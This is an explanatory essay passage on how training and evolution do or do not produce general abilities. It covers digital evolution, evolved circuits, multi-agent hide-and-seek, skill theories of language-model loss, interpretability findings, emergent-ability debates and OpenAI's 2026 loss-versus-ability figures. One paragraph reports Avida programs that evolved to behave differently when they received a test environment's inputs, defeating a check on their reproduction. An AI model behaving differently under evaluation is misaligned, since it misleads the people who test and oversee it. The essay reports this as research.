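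EQU was also a named target with the largest reward, so Avida doesn't show a complex ability arising without a reward for it. The researchers checked what would have happened to the decisive mutations if EQU had not been rewarded. In 20 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation would have been harmful, usually because it damaged some other function. In the other three it would have been beneficial anyway, so EQU could have begun to spread as a by-product, but nothing would have protected it from later mutations.

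### Surprising circuits with narrow abilities

Two well-known experiments in electronics produced results that their designers did not expect. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. He used a chip whose internal connections can be changed by software, and scored each candidate design on the real chip instead of in a simulation. The circuit had no clock, and its components reacted thousands of times faster than the tones varied.

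After several thousand generations, one design separated the tones almost perfectly. Some of its components had no wired path to the output, but the circuit worked worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. They apparently influenced nearby components through physical effects that chip designers normally try to suppress. The design also performed worse when he loaded it onto a different part of the same chip.

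Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported a similar surprise in 2002. They were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular electrical wave, and they scored candidates on the wave at the output. Some of the successful circuits worked as radio receivers, amplifying signals from nearby computers instead of generating a wave themselves. Tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

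These results were unintended in that nobody foresaw them, but both circuits did what the score rewarded, and neither gained a broad ability. Thompson's could distinguish two tones, and the radio could pick up whatever signal was in the room. If anything, they were narrower than ordinary engineered circuits, since one depended on a particular patch of silicon and the other on nearby computers. Their methods were surprising because the experimenters had assumed limits that the score did not impose.

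*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects many researchers' first-hand accounts of evolving programs that exposed unknown bugs, defeated their designers' intentions, or arrived at solutions strikingly like those in nature. In one well-known case, Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, tried to stop organisms from evolving faster reproduction. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Reproduction sped up anyway, because programs in the surviving lineages did not copy themselves when they received the test environment's distinctive inputs.

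The collection shows that such surprises happen in many kinds of system, but not how often they happen. Researchers contributed the cases they found memorable and left out the uneventful runs. The stories also give little support to the idea that optimisation tends to produce general abilities, because many of them are about an unexpected way to get a particular score.

### What a richer environment adds

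Thompson's circuit faced the same two tones in every generation. The problem can also change as the learners improve, most simply when they compete with each other. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders were rewarded when all of them were out of sight and penalised when any of them was visible, and seekers received the opposite. Neither side was rewarded for touching objects.

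Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders began barricading themselves in with boxes. Seekers then started using ramps to climb over the walls, and hiders responded by locking the ramps in place before the search began. Later, seekers found they could climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which the simulated physics allowed, and hiders began locking the boxes too. Each successful strategy created a new problem for the other side, so the game kept supplying intermediate steps that Lenski and his colleagues had to write into Avida by hand.

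Baker and colleagues also tested whether the agents had learned anything more general. They gave the agents five new tasks involving memory and handling objects, and compared them with agents trained in other ways or not at all. With further training, the hide-and-seek agents did somewhat better on three of the tasks but not on the other two. Much of what looked like an understanding of tools was probably skill at this game.

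Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) at Harvard's Kempner Institute have gone further and removed the reward. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, they simulated worlds of up to a million squares, with populations of more than 60,000 agents. A small neural network controls each agent and does not learn during the agent's life. An agent that gathers enough water, energy and "biomass" can produce a child whose network is a slightly mutated copy of its own.

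In a world with sea on one side and a beach on the other, the early agents often wandered ashore and died of thirst, leaving their biomass on the land. Agents that could sense only their own state and the square they occupied usually failed to find their way back to the sea. In one typical run, their deaths moved nearly all the biomass out of the sea, and the population died out. But the biomass on the beach was food for any agent that could make the return trip. When the researchers gave agents a compass, some lineages evolved to travel inland, eat and return to the water. This happened in all four runs at each world size from 256 × 256 squares upwards. It happened less reliably in smaller worlds, where populations were more likely to go extinct first.

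The layout also mattered. On an island, where walking straight east or west always leads back to water, compass-bearing agents evolved the behaviour in all four runs. Around a lake, where no such simple rule works, they evolved it in two runs and died out in the other two. With so few runs, the exact proportions mean little, but the results fit the idea that an ability evolves more easily when a simple version of it already helps.

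*What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), an article from the institute, presents the work as intelligent behaviour emerging without a specific goal or objective. This is true of the programming, since no formula assigns points for foraging. But reproduction was still the objective, as it is in nature, and selection favoured the trips inland because agents that made them left more descendants. The researchers also chose the terrain, the resources and the sensors. Their results show how much those choices affect which abilities evolve, but not that abilities appear without selection.

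### Where novelty stops

Each of these systems eventually ran short of new problems. In the beach world, the compass-bearing agents had cleared the accumulated food after about 200,000 steps, and the population changed little in the rest of the two-million-step simulation. The lineage traced in Avida ended with all nine rewarded functions, after which its programs could still become more efficient, but no rewarded functions were left to evolve. In hide-and-seek, new strategies stopped appearing once the hiders had learned to lock everything the seekers could use.

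Researchers in artificial life have seen this pattern for decades. Tierra, a program that Thomas Ray wrote around 1990, also contained self-copying code that competed for computer time. It soon produced parasites that used other programs' copying instructions, and then hosts that resisted them, but its runs eventually stopped producing new kinds of organism. Artificial systems have mostly failed to achieve open-endedness, the ability to keep innovating.

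Improvement can continue after novelty has become rare. Lenski's bacteria are still adapting, although mutations with large benefits have become scarcer, and after decades eleven of the twelve populations still cannot use a plentiful food in their environment. Running an optimisation process for longer does not guarantee a new kind of ability, even when one is possible and would be useful.

Clune accepts that even evolution needs the right conditions. He proposes automating the design of networks and their learning rules, and generating environments for them to learn in. In 2019 he considered generating environments the hardest and least studied part. The Kempner team hopes that larger worlds will eventually produce animals as flexible as a bird or an octopus. Aaron Walsman, who leads the work, told John that nobody yet knows whether this requires a large world or whether a small, well-designed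 one would be enough.

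## Why would training to predict text produce other abilities?

Designers of artificial worlds have to supply the problems their agents learn to solve, but developers of language models can use text that people wrote for other reasons. Predicting recipes, exam answers, court judgments and bug reports takes different kinds of knowledge.

Some text records the result of work, and predicting it well can require the ability to do that work. In a correct text, the number after "37 × 24 =" is 888. Grammar and word frequencies don't help to predict it. A model could have memorised the answer if the same problem appeared in its training text, but there are 8,100 ways to multiply one two-digit number by another, and 81 million ways to multiply two four-digit numbers. For long enough numbers, memorising becomes impractical, and a model can reliably give the right answer a high probability only by calculating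 it. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes this point with "2534 + 7261 =", and adds that predicting a conversation between two physicists requires a good deal of physics.

So being able to multiply would lower the loss, and training could select for it in Sober's sense. Whether training does produce it depends on how much the skill lowers the loss, and on whether a simpler trick would lower it nearly as much.

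### What a skill is worth

Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to a multiplication, and that learning to multiply cuts the loss on each of those tokens by 5 nats. That is the difference between an even guess among about 150 numbers and certainty. The average loss then falls by

5 × 0.000001 = 0.000005 nats

Learning subject-verb agreement reduces the loss far more. If agreement matters for one token in a hundred and learning it lowers the loss by only half a nat each time, the average loss falls by 0.005 nats, a thousand times as much.

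Gradient descent averages over many examples, so common patterns dominate the early updates. A model learns which words are frequent, and which tend to follow each other, long before it can do arithmetic. Rarer skills can still be learned, but later. If multiplications appear once every million tokens, a training run of ten trillion tokens contains ten million of them, and each one pushes the parameters slightly towards the right answer.

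A model can learn a skill in steps. Suppose it must complete "37 × 24 =", that "888" is a single token, and that the model knows only that the answer has three digits. Spreading its probability evenly over the 900 candidates gives a loss of ln 900, or 6.8 nats. If it also multiplies the last digits (7 × 4 = 28), only the 90 candidates ending in 8 remain, and the loss falls to 4.5. A rough estimate that the answer lies between 850 and 949 leaves ten candidates and a loss of 2.3. The full calculation is needed only to remove the last 2.3 nats. In Avida, EQU never evolved unless Lenski and his colleagues also rewarded simpler functions. Training on ordinary text often rewards simpler skills without anyone arranging it. This also means a model can get most of the reward without learning the full skill.

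### Skills in order of frequency

Michaud and colleagues turned the idea that common things come first into a theory, which they call the quantisation model. They assume that prediction breaks down into separate pieces of knowledge or skill, and that a model either has a given piece or lacks it. They also assume that models learn the most useful pieces first, and that the pieces differ in usefulness according to a power law. The k-th piece helps with a randomly chosen token with probability

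pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and α is a positive constant. In the simplest version, each token depends on at most one piece, and every piece saves the same amount wherever it applies. A model that has learned the first n pieces still pays for the lack of all the others. Its avoidable loss is therefore proportional to their combined frequency, which is roughly

pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + … ∝ n^−α

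If α = 0.4, the hundredth skill comes up 100^1.4, or about 630, times less often than the first. If a model needs the same number of examples to learn each skill, it needs about 630 times as much text to learn the hundredth as to learn the first. Doubling the number of skills removes only about 24 per cent of the avoidable loss. The average loss can fall smoothly even though the model learns each skill all at once.

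To check that this can happen, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with 500 tasks. Each input is a string of ones and zeros, and one part of the string identifies the task. The network has to determine whether three particular digits in the other part, chosen for that task, contain an odd or even number of ones. Some tasks appeared much more often than others, following the power law with α = 0.4. Larger networks and larger training sets solved more of the tasks, roughly in order of frequency. The loss on a single task stayed high and then dropped, while the average loss followed a smooth curve. But the researchers had built separate skills and a power law into the data, so the experiment shows only that the theory works where its assumptions hold.

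It is much less clear whether they hold for language. Michaud and colleagues looked at Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same text. For a few tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on a single skill. For most tokens, it fell at several sizes. This fits the theory if most tokens depend on several skills, but a theory in which nothing is discrete would explain it just as well.

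They also tried to find the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently, and grouped those whose loss would respond similarly to changes in the same parameters. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a numbered sequence. The theory predicted that group sizes would fall off with an exponent of −1.08, and they measured −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with their theory but also with many others.

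The assumption that skills are independent is probably wrong too, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. Long division requires subtraction, for example, so people learn subtraction first, however often each appears. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantisation model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls as training goes on. It offers a "Domino" model in which common training methods that adapt the size of each step speed up the learning of later skills. Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, instead treat new abilities as the behaviour that a network approaches as its size, data and training time grow without limit. They describe the theoretical understanding of the subject as "very limited", which still seems right. The basic prediction that rare skills tend to come later needs much less theory and doesn't depend on skills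 being discrete.

### Combinations that the training text never contained

Chatbots can combine skills in ways that few training documents demonstrate, such as explaining a tax rule as a sea shanty. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, tried to show that this ability to combine skills follows from falling loss.

In Arora and Goyal's theory, understanding a passage requires several skills, drawn at random from a very large set. They use an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". Working out who "they" are takes grammar, an understanding of "because", and some knowledge of councillors and demonstrations. Readers have no doubt about the answer, so a model that gives each group a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, all of it avoidable.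 Arora and Goyal assume that multiple-choice questions like this capture a model's avoidable loss in general. They also take as given an empirical finding that making both the model and its training text ten times larger roughly halves that loss.

Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10 per cent of passages. Because skills mix at random, few skills can have most of their appearances in those passages. Arora and Goyal can therefore prove statements such as "at least 80 per cent of skills go wrong in at most 16 per cent of the passages that need them". Now suppose that making the model and its data ten times larger reduces the failure rate to 5 per cent. If all the passages are joined in pairs, at most 10 per cent of the pairs contain a mistake. This is the rate that single passages had before, so the same proof now covers pairs of skills. A second tenfold increase extends it to groups of four,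 and a third increase extends it to groups of eight.

Their example has 10,000 skills and a model that handles single skills well after training on ten billion tokens. Three tenfold increases bring the training text to ten trillion tokens, or 10¹³. There are about 10³² ways to choose eight skills, so the text can contain only a tiny fraction of these combinations, yet the theory predicts that the model will be competent at most of them.

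This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. When Arora and Goyal join two passages, they add no question that depends on both, so a model can pass by handling each passage separately. Explaining tax law in a shanty, by contrast, means explaining the law and writing the shanty in the same sentence. The guarantee also covers only the kind of text the model trained on, and it assumes that skills are mixed at random, which is only approximately true of real text. Finally, the theory does not explain why the loss falls.

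Direct tests give it some support. In *Skill-Mix* (2023), Dingli Yu and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, picked language skills and a topic at random and asked models to write a few sentences that used all of them. OpenAI's GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, and the researchers calculated that many of these combinations were unlikely to have appeared in its training text. But such answers are hard to grade. In an example that Arora and Goyal print, a chatbot was asked to show an understanding of physics and responded by mentioning a sunset.

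### Learning from the prompt

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, could pick up a task from examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. They gave it some worked examples followed by an unfinished one, and it completed the unfinished one in the same way, without any change to its parameters.

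With fifty examples in the prompt, GPT-3 answered about 80 per cent of three-digit additions correctly, but only 29 per cent of two-digit multiplications. Those scores are now out of date, but the check for memorisation is still useful. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating rather than looking answers up.

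In-context learning is easier to understand if we look at what helps to predict a long document. Names recur, lists keep the same format, and a quiz with nine questions about capital cities will probably have a tenth. A model that uses the earlier part of a document to predict the later part will lower its loss almost everywhere, so by the arithmetic above, it should learn to do this early.

Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a mechanism for part of it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Most language models are transformers, networks whose layers contain components called attention heads. At each position in the text, an attention head selects earlier positions and brings information forward from them. An induction head works with a head in an earlier layer to continue a sequence that has occurred before.

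Suppose a story mentions "Zelda Quarrington" and, two pages later, "Zelda" again. To keep things simple, treat each name as one token.

1. At the position of "Quarrington", the head in the earlier layer copies in the information that the token just before it was "Zelda".
2. At the second "Zelda", the induction head looks for an earlier position that carries the information "preceded by Zelda". It finds "Quarrington" and makes that token more probable as the next one.

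The circuit works for names that never appeared in the training text, because it depends on the repetition and not on the name. Some induction heads also match tokens that are similar but not identical, so they can continue a pattern such as a list of English words with their French translations.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with two or more layers, this measure improved sharply during a short period early in training, and induction heads formed in the same period. Models with one layer cannot build the two-step circuit that induction heads use, and they showed no such improvement. When the researchers altered the architecture so that one layer was enough, the improvement appeared there too. This is strong evidence that induction heads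 cause the improvement in small models. In large ones, the researchers could mostly show only that the two happened together.

More recent work has narrowed the claim. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, which produce a compact representation of the task, across 12 language models. They found that learning a task from examples depends mainly on function vector heads, especially in larger models. Disabling induction heads had less effect. But many function vector heads had started training as induction heads, so simple copying may have been a step towards a more general ability.

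### A board and a clock

General methods are easier to look for in small networks trained on one well-understood task. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players take turns to place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip their opponent's discs. The network received only the name of the square for each move, without the board or the rules, and learned to predict the next move. Of the moves it predicted, 99.99 per cent were legal. It did almost as well when the researchers left one of the four possible opening moves, and every game that began with it, out of the training data, so it cannot have been reproducing games it had memorised.

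Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a small separate network, to identify the contents of each square from the transformer's internal activity, and it was right about 98 per cent of the time. That alone does not show that the transformer used this information, so they altered its activity until the probe gave a different colour for one disc. The transformer's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. In 2023, Neel Nanda and others found that a much simpler probe also worked if it classified discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Representing the board helped the network lower its loss, just as the warmth of a thick coat helps raise a polar bear's fitness.

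In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and other colleagues also worked out how a network does modular addition. Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 makes 37. The researchers trained a small transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon answered all of those correctly but did badly on the rest, as it would if it had memorised them. After thousands more passes through the same sums, it began to answer the others correctly.

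By then it was using trigonometry. The network turns each number into an angle, as if marking it on the clock face, and adds two angles with the help of identities that appear in school textbooks:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The network, trained to do modular addition, scores each possible answer c by the cosine of an angle proportional to a + b − c. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. The network does this at several frequencies at once, which makes the right answer stand out from its neighbours. Nobody programmed this method, so the result shows that training can find a general method. It doesn't show that training produces untargeted abilities, because modular addition was the objective.

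Real language models do something similar, though messier. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized models place numbers on a helix, a spiral that combines a number's size with its position on several clock faces, and add by combining these positions. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, 2024) had described some of the same models quite differently, as using a "bag of heuristics" made up of many separate neurons, each responding to a pattern such as an answer within a certain range or with a certain remainder.

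*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of components estimates the size of the answer, while another computes its last digit, 5. Any run of ten consecutive whole numbers contains only one that ends in 5, so a good enough estimate and the last digit together give the exact answer. The same last-digit components were active in text that contained no written sum, such as a journal citation in which the year can be calculated from the volume number and the year the journal began. The argument from prediction requires cases like this, in which arithmetic helps to predict text that hardly anyone would think of as arithmetic training.

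### Orbits without gravity

The strongest evidence against assuming that good prediction implies general understanding comes from a study of planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions very accurately because he knew that they follow ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and applied to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits makes the same advance.

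They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded positions at regular intervals. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

Vafa and colleagues then trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. If the transformer had learned to predict orbits by way of something like Newton's law, it should have needed very few examples. They gave it 1 per cent of the correct forces for the planets of our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described the predicted forces. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁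 and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the program came up with

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

Four other samples each gave a different formula, all equally absurd. When the program was given a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities, it produced Newton's law every time.

A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so no model could learn the mass from the planet's motion. That could have made the test unfair, but Vafa and colleagues allowed for it. In the test on our solar system they rescaled the forces so that the planet's mass made no difference, and in the larger test they supplied two correct forces from every trajectory. They also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the result was still nonsense.

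They found the same weakness in Othello. They took networks that had learned to predict moves, gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, and trained the networks on a small number of labelled games. If a network relies on the board position, it should give the same label to two move lists that lead to the same board. On a scale from 0 (no better than an uninformative model) to 1 (perfect), the transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 on this, and one with no prior Othello training scored 0.71. The trained transformer was also worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 to the other's 0.84.

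Vafa and colleagues found that networks with better scores on the labelling test also did better on sensible tasks, such as saying which player has more discs. This makes the test harder to dismiss on the grounds that arbitrary labels are an odd thing to learn.

This does not contradict Li and colleagues, who showed that a network's activity encodes the board and that the network uses it to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues showed that such networks do not necessarily rely on the board when they learn something new. They also found a likely reason. When they trained one network to reconstruct the board, the result often contained mistakes, but its legal moves frequently matched those on the real board. The network had recovered enough of the board to predict legal moves. That task does not require distinguishing between boards that permit the same moves, and the networks tended to treat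 such boards alike.

### Kepler was the better predictor

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) re-examined the planet experiment to find out what had gone wrong. Part of the problem was how Vafa and colleagues had turned positions into tokens. They had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. An untrained transformer treats the tokens for neighbouring intervals as unrelated, like those for "cup" and "parliament", and has to learn from the data which intervals are close together. Vafa and colleagues' transformer had learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues reconstructed its internal map of space, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. A network with such a poor map cannot measure distance accurately, and the law of gravitation depends on distance.

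So Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up as the transformer predicted one step after another, and its predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions during training fixed this, because the transformer learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. It then predicted orbits better than the version that used tokens.

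Given 100 past positions, the transformer still worked as Kepler might have, fitting a curve to them and extending it, rather than computing the force as Newton would. Its activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force only approximately. When Liu and colleagues gave it only the last two positions, its activity instead encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse only approximately.

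Two positions are enough for Newton's method. If r is the planet's position, a its acceleration and Δt a short interval of time, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

The two positions give the planet's velocity, and gravity gives its acceleration. Two points are not enough to fit an ellipse in the usual way, so restricting the input removed that shortcut and left the transformer to predict the planet's motion from its velocity and acceleration.

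In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the transformer with the longer memory, which fitted Kepler's ellipses, predicted orbits better than the one that used Newton's law. A hundred slightly inaccurate positions determine an ellipse very well, whereas two give a poor estimate of velocity. Vafa and colleagues had found a model that predicted well without using Newton's law. The result from Liu and colleagues suggests that more training or a lower loss would not necessarily change this, since the law of gravitation was not the best solution for the training objective.

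Liu and colleagues used a simpler problem than the original, with a single interval between observations and the same central mass for every orbit. Their evidence that the transformer "had" the force comes from probes, as in Li's first experiment with Othello. They speculate that a Newtonian model would do much better in situations unlike its training data.

### When is a general method worth learning?

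The networks that learned clock arithmetic and the networks that learned orbits could both use a shortcut. The clock arithmetic network at first memorised the training sums. It later switched to a trigonometric method because Nanda and colleagues trained it with weight decay, a penalty that continually shrinks the parameters. Memorising thousands of separate answers takes larger parameters than using one method that covers them all, so the penalty favoured the method even after the network had answered every training sum correctly. Without such a penalty, the network in their experiments went on memorising. For orbits, the shortcut was the ellipse, which is compact, works for every planet in the data and copes well with noise, and nothing in the objective favoured replacing it.

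A general method therefore has an advantage when the training data contain many cases that the shortcut gets wrong, or can cover only by taking up much of the network. Long multiplication is an example, because there are far too many products to store. Variety in the data matters for a similar reason. Vafa's transformer was trained only on orbits, so a method that also covered falling apples would have given it no advantage. Ordinary text includes exercises about falling apples, tides, satellites and bathroom scales. A single idea of force would help with all of them and take up less of the network than a separate trick for each. This is a plausible reason to expect more general methods from language models than from a model of orbits, but it is an inference from small experiments, and Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics even in language models trained on very varied text.

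We can't tell from the loss alone which kind of solution a model has learned, because a good shortcut and a general method give nearly the same predictions on familiar text. Their predictions differ on unfamiliar cases, such as longer numbers, boards that no real game would reach, or a question about force when the model has only predicted the positions of planets. A model that fails such a test may still be very useful for its original task, as Kepler's ellipses were for predicting where planets would be.

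## Do new abilities appear suddenly, and does the loss predict them?

A model's loss doesn't show which method the model has learned, but it might still show how capable the model is. That would be useful, because developers can forecast the loss well. In their paper on GPT-3, Brown and colleagues fitted a simple formula to models of many sizes:

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of roughly 10²⁰ operations. Ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 10 per cent. Developers could forecast abilities too if they improved this steadily, but two papers reported in 2022 that many did not.

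### Smooth loss, sudden scores

Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described the contrast in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). In one of their examples, three-digit addition, the full-size GPT-3 scored about 80 per cent, the version with 13 billion parameters scored 8 per cent, and versions with fewer than 6 billion scored under 1 per cent. The loss fell smoothly over the same range. A developer could therefore be confident that a larger model would be better overall, and worth paying for, without knowing what it would be able to do.

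Jason Wei and colleagues gave the phenomenon its usual name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. One of their many examples is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much computation did much better. Another test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model scored at chance, but Google's PaLM, which used several times more computation, scored above it. Chance-level scores in smaller models are therefore weak evidence that larger models will also lack an ability.

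The models in both papers are long obsolete, but the dispute the papers started continues. It is partly about whether the models' abilities really jump or whether the jumps come from how the tests are scored.

### Partial credit

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how answers are marked. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and is marked right only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

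| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten tokens are right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a percentage point to the success rate, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 24 points. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has about a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, which makes it look the same as a model with no ability.

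Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted how many changes an answer needed to become correct, instead of accepting only perfect answers, the models improved gradually with size. Testing the models on many more questions showed that even the small ones did better than chance. The researchers found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under two scoring methods, one that accepted only exact matches and one that gave credit only for picking the right option. They also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in networks that process images by choosing a score with a sharp cut-off.

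This explains many of the early examples, but it doesn't make the abilities unreal, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that it did. A program that is 90 per cent right is of little use to someone who needs it to work, and a payment to an account number with one wrong digit goes to the wrong person. For such tasks the success rate on whole answers is the figure that matters, and it rises from almost nothing to 90 per cent. The objection shows that this rise needn't mean something sudden happened inside the model. It also gives forecasters some hope, because measuring accuracy per token could have shown that the improvement was coming.

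Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection by pointing out that jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, where errors can't accumulate over a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that these jumps can disappear too, if the scoring uses the probabilities a model gives to the options instead of only its top choice. They used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between those probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest), so lower scores are better. But a smoother curve doesn't always show growing ability. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither model's probabilities contain any information about the answer, so an improving Brier score may only mean that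 a model has become less overconfident.

Some jumps appear under any reasonable choice of score. When induction heads formed in the small transformers that Olsson and colleagues studied, the loss curve showed a bump, even though the loss gives partial credit. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained on clock arithmetic is a more complicated case. Its accuracy on new sums rose abruptly, but the researchers found that the trigonometric method inside it had been developing for some time beforehand. A sudden improvement in a network's abilities may therefore have a gradual cause that nobody was measuring.

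### Plotting ability against loss

Wei and colleagues noticed that a model's size did not reliably predict its abilities. On 14 of the BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Something other than the number of parameters must therefore matter, and PaLM's training differed in several ways, including its data.

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues proposed using the loss instead in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them repeatedly during training. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly did about equally well if their losses were equal. On some tests, such as trivia questions, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems,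 scores stayed near the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, and then began to rise. For the multiple-choice exams, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues switched to the Brier score or the probability of the correct option.

This is the best evidence that some abilities have a real threshold, because the models shared their data and tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). A loss of 2.2 may not mean the same thing for models with different data or a different tokenizer. The loss depends on which text the model is predicting, and program code, for example, is usually more predictable than prose.

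Even on the same text, a model with a lower loss can be less accurate. Suppose there are always two possible answers. Model A gives the right one a probability of 0.6 every time, so its top choice is always right and its loss is 0.51 nats. Model B gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 in nine cases out of ten and 0.3 in the tenth, so it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, yet its loss is only 0.13 nats. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses the general problem and finds that a more confident model will have a lower loss only if its accuracy has also risen enough to justify its confidence. Model B can have a lower loss despite being less accurate because Model A is so underconfident.

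The training data also affect which tests a model does well on. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) measures how surprising a test's words are, given only how often each word occurs in the training text. In its pretraining experiments, models scored higher when the words were less surprising. Two models trained on different collections may therefore have quite different abilities even if they have the same loss on some common text. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the collection the same, which isn't possible when comparing models from different companies or models released years apart.

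### OpenAI's figures

In November 2026 OpenAI made a much broader claim for the loss and published figures to support it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay dated 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, "training a compressor" on a very large amount of data. He treats compression and prediction as equivalent because a good predictor can be used to store text compactly, with fewer bits for tokens to which it gives a higher probability. He wants developers to track progress on this process and use it as a basis for shared safety limits.

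If the cross-entropy loss is L, the perplexity is e^L, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the usual calculation, which uses natural logarithms, so OpenAI's figures are in nats per token. The figures are for base models, which have been through pretraining but no later stage. OpenAI measured their loss on what Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* calls a fixed, held-out snapshot of company code, meaning code that OpenAI kept out of the training data.

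Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the main levels and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. The table's middle column converts each loss into a probability. A model that gave every correct token this probability would have that loss.

| Loss (nats per token) | Equivalent probability | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
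| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of written-out reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

The mathematical results impressed Pachocki most. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, he writes, answers to questions he and his colleagues had long thought about began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks deep learning research could change just as suddenly.

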